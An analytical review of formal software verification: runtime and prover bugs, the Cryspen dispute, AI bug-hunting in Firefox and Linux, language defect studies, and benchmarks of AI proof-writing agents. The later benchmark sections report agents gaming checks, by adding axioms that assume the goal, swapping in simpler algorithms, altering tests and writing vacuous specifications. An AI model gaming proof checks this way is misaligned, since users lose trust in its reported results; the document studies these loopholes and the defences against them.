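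If the recorded size is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the result is worse. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records, and the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and reading the file into them overwrites whatever comes next in memory. Attackers often use buffer overflows like this one to take control of a program. The runtime is C++ code that every Lean program relies on, and the bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. A fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

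A size check in the parser would have stopped this ZIP file both times, but the runtime would still have been unsafe for other programs. The runtime's flaw is the same kind of mistake as the one in Bentley's binary search, and it is in a part of the system that Lean's users have to trust.

The clean result for lean-zip's verified code is only limited evidence for the value of the round-trip proof. Lean normally requires either a proof or a run-time check that each array access is in range, so an unverified Lean program might well have survived the same attack. The agent gave Lean's type system much of the credit for the result.

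### Correct answers that leak secrets

Suppose a specification requires a password check to return true exactly when the guess is right. A check that compares letters from left to right and stops at the first mismatch meets this specification, but it takes slightly longer when more of the first letters are right. An attacker who can measure the difference in time can find an eight-letter lowercase password one letter at a time, in at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses instead of up to 209 billion.

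In Lean, we can prove this function equal to a safer one that always compares every letter, because the two return the same result for every input. Anything true of one is then true of the other, so no theorem about the functions alone can distinguish the leaky version from the safe one. This is a drawback of equational reasoning, which is otherwise very useful in functional programming. To rule out the leak, engineers have to model how the code executes and prove, for example, that no branch or memory address depends on the secret.

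A model of execution may be out of date. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a paper about the fine print of formal proofs, gives the example of code that reads `a[i]` only if `i` is less than the array's length. Before 2018, an engineer might have used a reasonable model to prove that data beyond the end of the array can't affect the processor's cache when this code runs. The Spectre attack showed that many processors guess the outcome of the test and read `a[i]` before they know whether the index is allowed. They discard the value if the guess was wrong, but the cache still changes, and an attacker can detect the change by timing later reads. The engineer's proof would still be valid for the model, but would no longer support the claim about those processors.

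seL4's confidentiality proof left out timing from the start. Its developers have since worked on what they call time protection, in which the kernel clears or divides up the caches that programs share.

The proof also missed a leak unrelated to timing. When Murray and his colleagues published it, they warned that a port of seL4 to a processor with extra registers might fail to clear them when switching between programs. One program could then leave a message there for another, and the proof would still pass. Within a month, Anna Lyons found a leak of this kind on the ARM processor the proof already covered. The processor records whether a program has reserved a memory location, and seL4 wasn't clearing that record. The kernel never used the record, so the team had left it out of their model. In response, they proved a confidentiality property for a detailed model of the ARM instruction set,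 mainly to check whether they had missed anything else.

### When the prover is wrong

Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in the programs around the provers but did not set out to examine the provers' own reasoning, so their study doesn't measure how often a prover accepts a false statement, which is called a soundness bug. Researchers who test SMT solvers with random formulas, much as Csmith tests compilers, have found soundness bugs in Z3 and its main competitors. Rocq's developers keep a public list of bugs that let users prove false statements.

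A person trying to prove something true is unlikely to hit such a bug by accident, but an AI that makes millions of attempts and stops at the first one the prover accepts is more likely to. The usual defence is to recheck the finished proof with independently written kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark for such proof checkers, opened in April 2026, according to Lean's website.

The biggest test of this defence so far came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He developed the proof with Claude. It is a Lean library of about 17 million lines, too long for anyone to read. The next day, the organizations behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct.

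Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof was checked with Lean's official kernel, two checkers called con-leche and con-ron, and others written in different programming languages. These ran on an exported copy of the proof that contained no executable code, in case the original files contained something malicious. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes further checks, documented by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, which found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and that a rebuild on an isolated machine exactly reproduced the export of more than 61 billion bytes. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the verification and found no errors.

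Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* concedes that Lean has had bugs, but argues that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Compiler tests with Csmith provide some support by analogy, since Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a test program. But they also cite an older experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers working separately often made the same mistakes, so separate development doesn't guarantee different bugs.

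Separate kernels also can't protect against a flaw in Lean's logic, since they all implement the same rules. Con-leche and con-ron address this more directly, because each comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect proof. But any proof that Lean's rules are sound has to assume something beyond those rules, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency.

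The remaining risk is that the theorem doesn't state the Riemann hypothesis. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that it matches Mathlib's statement. That statement is only a few lines long, so mathematicians can read it. In one respect, this proof is easier to trust than verified software, because the theorem doesn't have to run and so doesn't have to handle a network, a disk or a ZIP file.

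As of December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct", but said nobody understands it yet.

### The argument over Cryspen

Independent kernels help only if someone runs the check. One accusation in a February 2026 dispute between Cryspen, which develops verified cryptographic software, and Symbolic Software, a firm that sells security services, was that nobody had. Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. In one, a 32-bit message counter could wrap around to zero, so the library would encrypt two messages with the same number, which must never be reused. This would take more than four billion messages,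 but could then let an attacker forge others.

Cryspen's defence was similar to the other bug hunts' findings. It attributed one bug to a fallback for a processor-specific instruction and another to an unverified wrapper around verified code, and wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked its GitHub account, closed its proposed fixes, accused it of acting in bad faith, and later adopted the fixes.

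Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* replied with three more bugs. All concern ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on encryption keys that uses arithmetic with the number 3,329, as in the earlier `reduce` example. One step expands a d-bit number `x` by multiplying it by 3,329, dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. To round a division this way, you add half the divisor first:

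```
standard:       (x * 3329 + 2^(d-1)) / 2^d
specification:  (x * 3329 + 1664) / 2^d
```

The specification adds half of 3,329, which is right for the opposite step, where 3,329 is the divisor. For d = 1 and `x` = 1, the standard gives 1,665 and the specification gives 2,496. The second bug was a missing conversion in the encryption specification. The third was a lemma that every 12-bit number in a certain list fits into one bit.

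The specification in the first bug is plainly wrong, but Symbolic Software slightly overstates the problem. It claims that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d that it lists. For d = 11, they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0.

The prover, F*, reported no error because it never checked the relevant proofs. By default, Cryspen's build settings made it accept slow modules without proof, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that changed the setting. Yet Cryspen's documentation listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified.

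Taken literally, Cryspen's statement is consistent with these three bugs. Symbolic Software says the running code was correct in the first two cases, and doesn't show it giving a wrong answer in the third. But I think Symbolic Software is right on the more important point. A customer who reads "verified" expects that somebody has run the proof, and for these modules apparently nobody had. Anyone buying verified software should ask for a complete build that skips nothing.

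### When attackers find nothing

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, arranged one of the most demanding tests of verified software in a programme called HACMS. Engineers rebuilt the software of a small drone and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, using seL4 on the helicopter to isolate the flight controls from less trusted programs. Professional attackers had easily taken over the original systems. In the later helicopter test, they had six weeks and began with control of one onboard program, but they couldn't break out of it or interfere with the flight. The engineers had also redesigned the system and used safer programming languages, so the proofs only partly explain the result.

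A bug hunt that finds nothing can still put a rough upper limit on a program's failure rate. If a program fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n. For lean-zip's 105.8 million executions, the limit would be about 1 in 35 million.

Lean's runtime miscalculated the memory it needed only for the 24 largest of the 2⁶⁴ possible sizes, so a size chosen at random would trigger the bug about once in 770 quadrillion attempts. But attackers don't choose inputs at random, and fuzzing exposed this bug because fuzzers deliberately try extreme values. A bug triggered by 24 unremarkable sizes could have gone undetected through all 105 million executions.

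Murray and van Oorschot argue that anyone who relies on fuzzing assumes the program will never reach a state the fuzzer didn't visit, which is almost certainly false for any large program. A proof depends instead on the model matching the real system and the real attacker, which may well be true but which the proof can't establish. They describe a proof as a guarantee about a model and say, as seL4's developers do, that it lets a reviewer concentrate on the assumptions. Building the proof also forces people to examine the system closely, which is often how they find vulnerabilities.

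Reading those assumptions takes work. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it. Murray and van Oorschot counted more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although its developers don't make such claims.

Murray and van Oorschot also point out that a proof can change the system it is about, sometimes for the worse. seL4's confidentiality theorem applies only if the mechanism that delivers device interrupts to programs is off, so device drivers have to check repeatedly for events. Some users would accept leaks through interrupts as long as memory stayed isolated. A weaker theorem for them probably exists, but nobody had proved it when Murray and van Oorschot wrote. If these users turn interrupts on, the existing theorem no longer assures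 them that memory is isolated, even though it may be.

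## Defect data and surveys of practitioners

Bug hunters found few faults in verified code, but this is evidence for verification only if unverified programs have more. Helm claimed that large unverified programs are full of errors. In 2026, AI models searched several of the world's most widely used programs and found hundreds of security flaws that years of testing had missed.

### Old flaws in Firefox and Linux

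Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in its Firefox browser in a typical month of 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits 271 of the April fixes to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was then sharing only with selected organizations. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them.

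Mozilla published short descriptions of 12 recently found bugs. One was 15 years old and another 20. In a third, which fuzzers had missed for years, a table with more than 65,535 rows on a web page could overflow a 16-bit number, similar to the overflow bug in Bentley's binary search.

One such bug is rarely enough for an attack, because Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, and an attacker usually needs further bugs to escape from it. Defences without proofs can work too. Mozilla's engineers saw the models repeatedly try a way out of the sandbox that an earlier redesign had closed.

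The Linux kernel shows a similar jump. In August 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains its stable versions, published a chart of fixed flaws listed in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. According to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a report on a Russian Linux site, releases 6.9 to 6.19 each fixed about 500 of these flaws, and release 7.2 fixed more than 1,500. Kroah-Hartman hinted that better bug-finding tools were the reason.

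In November, OpenAI reported on its own search of the Linux kernel's 40 million lines of code. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, AI agents flagged more than 2,300 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them, and wrote working attacks for 948 distinct flaws that let a user gain extra privileges. The search cost about $1.21 million, or roughly $1,300 for each of the 948. Maintainers had already patched 61 of them. TechRadar thought the report read like marketing for an unreleased model, but still took the results seriously.

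Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 high or critical in severity. By late May, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They judged 90.6% real and 62.4% high or critical. One flaw, in wolfSSL, a cryptography library known for its security, would have let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a bank's website.

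Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy" in these figures because developers had patched almost none of the flaws and Anthropic wouldn't release details. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, quotes Anthropic's count at the time as 97 patched out of 1,596 disclosed. Anthropic had already said that most disclosures were less than 90 days old, that some developers fix flaws without announcing it, and that volunteers were overloaded. Mozilla's numbers are harder to doubt because its own engineers fixed the bugs.

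### What a bug count measures

The number of bugs found in Firefox rose 17-fold between 2025 and April 2026 because its developers had a better way to look for them. A program with few known bugs may be well written, or nobody may have searched it properly. Mozilla says it hasn't found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 high-severity bugs in Firefox, although some of these may be in newer code.

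Defect totals also depend on whether they count bugs or CVE numbers. Mozilla groups the bugs its own staff find under shared CVE numbers, and in Firefox 150 three such numbers covered 316 bugs. In *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*, SecurityWeek inferred that many of the 271 bugs were probably minor because only three CVEs were credited to Claude. Mozilla's ratings later showed that two-thirds were high severity. Linux's developers deliberately assign CVE numbers even when they are unsure that a bug affects security, so some of the bugs they number may be harmless.

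Counting bug reports rather than fixes can exaggerate the number of defects. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* says the developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports because so many were poorly researched or fake. Google suspended a similar programme for open-source software.

A completed proof comes closer to a full count, at least of the ways in which a program departs from its specification. The seL4 proof exposed 144 defects, or one for every 60 lines of C, while OpenAI's 948 kernel flaws amount to one for every 42,000 lines. The gap is weak evidence of which program was better written, because the seL4 code was new and its defects included typing errors, whereas OpenAI counted only serious flaws in code that people had used for years. The gap does suggest that a search for serious security flaws leaves out many other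 defects.

Helm's claim holds up well for large programs like these. Firefox and Linux have had more testing than most software, so neglected programs of the same size probably have at least as many bugs. But this doesn't mean every large program needs a full proof. At least five of Mozilla's 12 published bugs involve using memory that the program had already released. Rust's ownership rules prevent this mistake in ordinary code without any proof from the programmer.

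### Seventeen languages on GitHub

If a language can rule out a whole class of mistakes, programs written in it might have fewer bugs overall. *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github* (Ray, Posnett and colleagues, 2014) looked for this effect in 729 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The projects used 17 languages and contained 1.58 million commits, or saved changes. The researchers counted a commit as a bug fix if its message contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error".

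They then fitted a model of this form, where L is a number for each language:

```
log(expected bug fixes) = a + b1·log(commits) + b2·log(age)
                            + b3·log(size) + b4·log(developers) + L
```

An average language has an L of 0. For C++, L was 0.23, and e^0.23 is about 1.26, so the model predicts about 26% more bug fixes for a C++ project than for an average project of the same age and size, with the same number of commits and developers. For Haskell, L was −0.23, or about 21% fewer. Eleven languages differed significantly from the average, and functional languages as a group had fewer bug fixes than procedural or scripting languages.

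Ray and colleagues warned that these effects were small, and that language explained less than 1% of the variation (strictly, of a related measure called deviance). That figure understates the importance of language, because most of the variation came from projects with more commits also having more bug-fixing ones. Language explained about 16% of the variation left after accounting for commits, more than a project's age, size and number of developers combined.

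### Four associations out of eleven

Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues spent more than six months checking this work and found serious errors in the data (*On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, 2019). For example, the original study had linked TypeScript most strongly with fewer bugs. But it identified languages by file extension, and many programs use TypeScript's extension, `.ts`, for translations of their menus and messages. Only 16 of the 41 projects labelled as TypeScript contained any, and the mislabelled projects included Bitcoin, one of the three most popular in the group.

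The bug labels were unreliable too. Ten professional developers reread 400 commits, with three judging each commit, and judged that 36% of those labelled as bug fixes were not bug fixes. One had received the label because "infix" contains "fix". The developers also found that 11% of the other commits were unlabelled bug fixes.

The table gives both sets of estimates for the eleven languages, converted to percentages. The two papers calculate the average slightly differently.

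| Language | Bug fixes compared with average, Ray and colleagues | After all corrections, Berger and colleagues | Still significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | +26% | +17% | Yes |
| Objective-C | +20% | +11% | No |
| C | +16% | +8% | No |
| PHP | +16% | +7% | No |
| Python | +11% | +6% | No |
| JavaScript | +6% | +3% | No |
| Ruby | −14% | −8% | Yes |
| Haskell | −21% | −11% | Yes |
| Scala | −24% | −12% | No |
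| Clojure | −25% | −14% | Yes |
| TypeScript | −35% | Removed | No |

Part of the disagreement is about statistics. Running 16 independent tests at the usual 5% cutoff gives a 56% chance of at least one false alarm. To reduce that risk, Berger and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests. Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, called this too strict and said that a milder correction preserves most of their results. They have a point, since seven associations, including those for C, Objective-C and Scala, remain significant at the 5% cutoff when the milder correction is applied to the cleaned data.

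But neither correction deals with the mislabelled commits. When Berger and colleagues simulated the labelling errors 100,000 times, the estimates for the significant languages shrank by a third to a half. They also found that the model's predicted ranges for new projects in C++ and Clojure, the two extremes, mostly overlapped.

In a second reply, *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²*, Berger, Maj and colleagues (2019) argued that the surviving results have no clear interpretation, since Haskell checks types before a program runs, Clojure doesn't, and Ruby isn't a functional language. This is a little unfair to the functional languages. Three of the four in the study, Clojure, Haskell and Scala, ended up 11% to 14% below average, and the fourth, Erlang, was about average. The pattern is weak, but advocates of functional programming would predict it. It is harder to tell whether the languages caused it.

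### Who chooses Haskell

Programmers choose their languages, and they choose them for particular jobs. Ray and colleagues suggested that certain personality types may prefer functional languages, so the result could be due to more careful programmers rather than the language. The most popular C projects in their sample included Linux, while the most popular Haskell projects included Pandoc, a document converter. An operating system is harder to get right, and its developers often can't use a language that manages memory for them.

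The study found no general relationship between a project's type and how bug-prone its language was. But it sorted most projects into six broad types, one of which contained both Linux and Memcached, a program that stores frequently used data.

Bug rates also tend to fall as a project matures, so older projects may make their languages look safer. The model adjusts for age, but only by assuming that age has the same simple effect everywhere. The projects aren't independent either, since 10% of the developers wrote half of the commits.

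Even with perfect labels, a study would count the bugs developers fixed rather than the bugs in the code. By this measure, Firefox, which is written largely in C++, would have looked far worse in April 2026 than in any month of 2025, because its developers were removing so many old flaws. The keyword search also missed many of one project's bug fixes because its developers wrote that they had "closed" issues rather than "fixed" them.

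An experiment can avoid some of these problems. Ray and colleagues describe one by Harrison and others that compared C++ with SML, a functional language. It found no significant difference in the total number of errors, although SML had more errors relative to the amount of code.

The data neither establish nor rule out that functional languages yield fewer errors. Helm's main argument for functional programming was that it makes code easier to verify, and counting bug fixes on GitHub can't test that.

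### Asking people who already use proofs

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) asked 130 experts about the past, present and future of formal methods, the group of techniques that includes formal verification. The respondents included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The abstract calls the survey "a family picture of key actors in formal methods". Its answers are therefore not a good measure of how well the methods work, because people rarely become leading experts in a field they consider useless.

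*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2018) reports on an online survey about critical software. The survey received 216 responses from professionals in Europe and North America and included both industrial and academic views. The responses showed a growing intention to use formal methods in industry, which the researchers took as a sign that people find them useful. But respondents rated the methods poorly on ease of use. The main obstacles were applying them to large systems, a lack of skills, and education. The results closely matched those of a 1993 survey.

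Complaints in such a survey deserve more weight than praise, because the respondents are probably more interested in formal methods than most programmers are. An engineer who tried a prover once and gave up is less likely to respond. If the respondents find the tools hard to use, the average programmer will probably find them harder.

None of these studies randomly assigned teams to build the same large system with or without proofs, which would be the most direct way to learn what verification adds. Berger and colleagues consider even a simpler experiment, in which several experienced teams write one application in different languages, too expensive to be practical. For a kernel like seL4, a randomized experiment would take about 100 person-years, assuming ten unverified versions at 2.2 person-years each and ten verified versions at 8, the developers' forecast for a second kernel.

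## Controlled tests of AI systems that write proofs

Researchers can give an AI system hundreds of small verification tasks for the price of the computing time, whereas a randomized experiment with human teams would take about a century of work. The system receives either a description of a program or a formal specification and must write code, a proof or both. It scores a point for each result the proof checker accepts. On one of these tests, the best score rose from under 5% to nearly 100% between 2025 and 2026.

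### A bank ledger, from task to verdict

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, describe a benchmark of 43 tasks, each based on a real software project. They illustrate the format with a small bank ledger. An agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run tools, has to write functions that create an account, check whether an account exists and look up its balance. One of the specifications, with shorter names, is:

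```
def createSpec (bank : Bank) : Prop :=
  ∀ id ledger,
    bank.hasAccount id ledger = false →
    bank.balance id (bank.create id ledger) = some 0
```

If an account doesn't exist and somebody creates it, its balance must be 0. (`some 0` means that the lookup found an account with a balance of 0.) The task file also contains a theorem stating that the agent's functions meet this specification, with `sorry` in place of the proof.

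Suppose the ledger is a list of pairs, each with an account number and a balance. The agent could write `create` so that it puts the pair `(id, 0)` at the front, and `balance` so that it returns the first balance listed for a number. The proof then takes two replacements:

```
balance id (create id ledger)
= balance id ((id, 0) :: ledger)
= some 0
```

The agent can run Lean and correct its errors for up to 90 minutes. The grader then copies the parts the agent is allowed to write into a fresh copy of the task and compiles the result. The grader rejects any proof that depends on an axiom outside an approved list. The agent must prove every specification to complete the task.

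Incorrect code can easily satisfy a single specification. If `hasAccount` always returned true, `createSpec` would hold whatever the other functions did, because the condition before the arrow would never be met. It would also hold if `balance` returned 0 for every account. Ye and colleagues therefore made sure that several specifications constrain each function in the tasks they took from Python projects.

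A failed proof doesn't show that the code is wrong. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues had models write programs for the 189 tasks in Verina, a benchmark of single Lean functions with formal specifications. If a program passed Verina's tests, the same model had 50 attempts to prove it correct and then 50 attempts to prove that it broke its specification on some input. Claude Opus 4.6 proved its programs correct for 29 of the 189 tasks (15.3%), and GPT-5.1 did so for 35. Another 113 of Claude's programs passed the tests, but Claude couldn't prove them right or wrong. Neither model proved any of its programs wrong, which could mean that the programs were correct or that the models were bad at finding counterexamples.

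### How fast the scores rose

The first scores were much lower. Verina's developers reported a best score of 4.9% for proofs in 2025, according to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026).

CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Lean tasks, is more demanding. The system reads a description in English, writes its own specification and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. Then it writes the code and proves that the code meets the reference. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that in the original evaluation, which allowed ten minutes per task, no method completed more than one of the 161 tasks.

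By May 2026, models had nearly solved some of these benchmarks. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), GPT-5.4 had to write both code and proofs for 423 Lean specifications from the vericoding benchmark. It solved 95.0% of them, with up to 50 model calls each. Better models only partly explain this result. When Yao repeated the benchmark's original method without extended reasoning, newer models from US companies did about as well as their predecessors. Scores rose sharply once the models could work as agents and search Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library.

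Ganguly and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, report that their system EasyProver "resolved" all 189 Verina tasks, meaning that it either proved each theorem or proved it false. EasyProver runs Anthropic's Fable 5 model without extra training. An agent can hand parts of a proof to other agents, which can do the same, and the hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. An earlier system from the company Harmonic had proved 160 of the Verina theorems and refuted 23, which suggests that about one task in eight paired a program with a specification it didn't meet.

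The tools around a model can matter as much as the model. Amrollahi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 Lean's error messages between attempts and limited each reply to 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words). It proved only 15.3% of its Verina programs correct. Sosso and colleagues ran the same model as an agent that could inspect unfinished proofs and search Mathlib. On CLEVER, it wrote a specification, code and a proof for 151 of the 157 possible tasks (96.2%), if we accept the specifications that the agent itself judged valid. The benchmarks differ, so the tools may not explain the whole gap, but a low score from a model without such tools is weak evidence of what an agent could do.

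### Aria's perfect score

A test on harder proofs used Iris, a Rocq library for separation logic that researchers use to verify concurrent programs, including parts of Rust's standard library. Proving a single Iris lemma can take an expert days. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a program that hands one lemma at a time to Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. If Rocq rejects the proof, Aria returns the error and the unfinished goal, and the agent tries again, up to thirty times.

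Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and all 217 in a set of proofs about Rust's libraries. It also proved all 318 lemmas in a library about regular languages, of which earlier AI systems had proved only about one in eight. Previous AI provers for Rocq had typically proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their tests. Kan and colleagues don't prescribe a method for the agent to follow. They attribute the results to pairing a capable general agent with a checker that reports exactly what went wrong.

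Iris is a public library, so Claude may have seen the human proofs during training. The 72 lemmas that Aria proved in Lean are better evidence. They also had proofs in Rocq, but nobody had yet translated them into the unfinished Lean version of Iris.

A perfect score on given lemmas also doesn't show that an agent can decide what to prove, which is a large part of verification. In the seL4 project, finding and proving invariants took most of the effort. Aria's agent didn't have to do this work, because the experts who built Iris had already chosen definitions that work and broken the theory into lemmas that follow from one another.

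### Whole projects and real arithmetic

Vero tests some of this missing work by requiring an agent to invent the intermediate lemmas for a whole project. The tasks contain 2,705 specifications in total. The table shows how many of the 43 projects each model completed when it wrote both the code and the proofs, and when it was given the code and wrote only the proofs.

| Model | Code and proofs | Proofs only |
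|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning effort | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

The best model proved 87.3% of the individual specifications and completed 63% of the projects. An average project has 63 specifications. If each had an independent 87.3% chance of success, Dijkstra's formula for programs with many parts would give about a 1 in 5,000 chance of proving them all. The actual completion rate is much higher because the failures cluster in a few hard projects, where many specifications depend on the same missing invariant.

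The models did worst on specifications whose proofs build on other proofs. Ye and colleagues measured the longest chain of helper lemmas behind each specification in one model's finished proofs. When agents wrote both code and proofs, the other runs proved 83.9% of specifications that needed no helper lemmas and 50.6% of those with chains of four or more. Agents also settled on their code early and rarely rewrote it when they got stuck on a proof. The Claude models were still writing proofs when time ran out, so a longer limit might raise their scores.

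Ganguly and colleagues built AEGIS, a different kind of hard test, because EasyProver had solved nearly all the problems in the existing ones. An AI agent writes Rust solutions to problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and Aeneas translates them into Lean. A second agent writes statements about the translated programs, which EasyProver tries to prove or refute. The proofs must handle machine arithmetic, so EasyProver must show, for example, that no addition overflows and that no loop reads past the end of a list, even when this has nothing to do with the answer.

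Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements (52.7%). It proved 84.1% of statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of those that set out a function's full contract. It refuted none and left 943 unresolved. Some of the 943 may be false because an AI wrote the statements, although a random search for counterexamples had already removed those that were easy to refute. The 52.7% is therefore a lower limit on the share of true statements that EasyProver can prove.

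### Simpler programs and added assumptions

An accepted proof may be about a different program from the one the user had in mind. Ye and colleagues found five cases in Vero where an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. The agents proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code. Vero's rules allow this, and the new programs gave correct results, but the specifications didn't cover efficiency. The substitution would matter more to someone who had asked an agent to verify an existing program. Ganguly and colleagues prevent such substitutions in AEGIS by making every statement refer to the translated program itself.

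An agent can also assume what it was supposed to prove. In Rocq or Lean, it could add an axiom that states the goal, and the kernel would accept a proof that relied on it. Aria blocks any edit that adds such an axiom or the word `Admitted`, Rocq's equivalent of `sorry`, and checks that the agent hasn't dropped or altered a lemma. Vero's grader checks the axioms and uses a second language model to look for subtler tricks. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to prove at its extra-high setting, 14% failed because the grader rejected the proof for cheating.

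These precautions are necessary because proof assistants weren't designed to prevent deliberate cheating. Their users were mostly mathematicians and engineers who wanted to know whether a theorem was true and gained nothing by getting a false proof accepted. A Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean builds it, and it can redefine notation so that a familiar formula means something else. These loopholes matter more when a company trains a model by rewarding it for every accepted proof, because training then reinforces any trick that gets a proof accepted.

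Baliuka (2026) wrote in a discussion among Lean users that resistance to hostile input didn't seem to be a priority for Lean's developers, though he knew of no language model that had exploited this to cheat on a benchmark. Lean's reference manual recommends a tool called lean4checker to deter simple attacks, but warns that a determined attacker could get past it with malformed files.

But most of these weaknesses are in the software around the kernel, and engineers can fix them. Rute (2025) asked in May for a tool that would compare an untrusted proof with a trusted statement of the theorem. The group that develops Lean then built Comparator, the strictest of Lean's checks. In December, Rute called it "at best, a beta version" and encouraged people to try it (*Does anyone use Comparator?*, 2025). By October 2026, Ganguly and colleagues were using it to decide whether to accept EasyProver's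 proofs.

Besides the theorem and the proof, Comparator needs a list of axioms the user permits. The example on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, allows only Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator also relies on several assumptions, which are listed on Reservoir. The sandbox that contains the untrusted proof must have no holes, and the user must not have compiled the proof beforehand, because compiling it could have altered the theorem. Lean's kernel must also be correct or, if the user turns on a second kernel, at least one of the two must be.

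This list is much shorter than the equivalent list for ordinary tests. Yao notes that coding agents sometimes change the tests they are supposed to pass, or write programs that return the expected answers without computing them. A checker like Comparator largely prevents cheating on a fixed theorem, but it can't help if the theorem poorly describes what the user wanted.

### Proofs that say very little

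Specifications that AI systems write for themselves can require almost nothing of the program. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt an earlier system in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, has Dafny verify it and translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming exercises and checked what each accepted program's postconditions required.

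| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The last row is harder to interpret than the middle one, because a postcondition can be good without referring to another file. The middle row shows that 94.7% of the "verified" programs on HumanEval had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked things like whether they finish, but not whether they give the right answer.

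The model may simply have followed its instructions. Vempaty and colleagues copied the earlier system's prompt, whose example has no postcondition. The example instead lists expected results in a form that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The table shows that a 99.1% acceptance rate can mean almost nothing, but it covers only one system and its prompt, and a different prompt might have given very different numbers.

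Most of the programs still passed the standard tests (1,519 of 1,640 attempts on HumanEval), but only 1,270 passed a stricter set. Dafny had accepted 1,625, so at least 355 of the programs it accepted failed a test in the stricter set.

Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires each verified part of a program to have at least one postcondition that refers to a separate specification. This rules out missing specifications but not weak ones. In one of their examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be at least 0, so a function that returns 0 for `[5, 3, 7]` passes. When they used the system to write Rust, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. Some of these failures may be due to the translation from Dafny or to faulty tests.

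On the second benchmark they also tested the specifications. One check turns a postcondition into a program and tests whether that program accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Another compares the precondition with the benchmark's own. Of the 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests, only 535 had specifications that also passed these checks.

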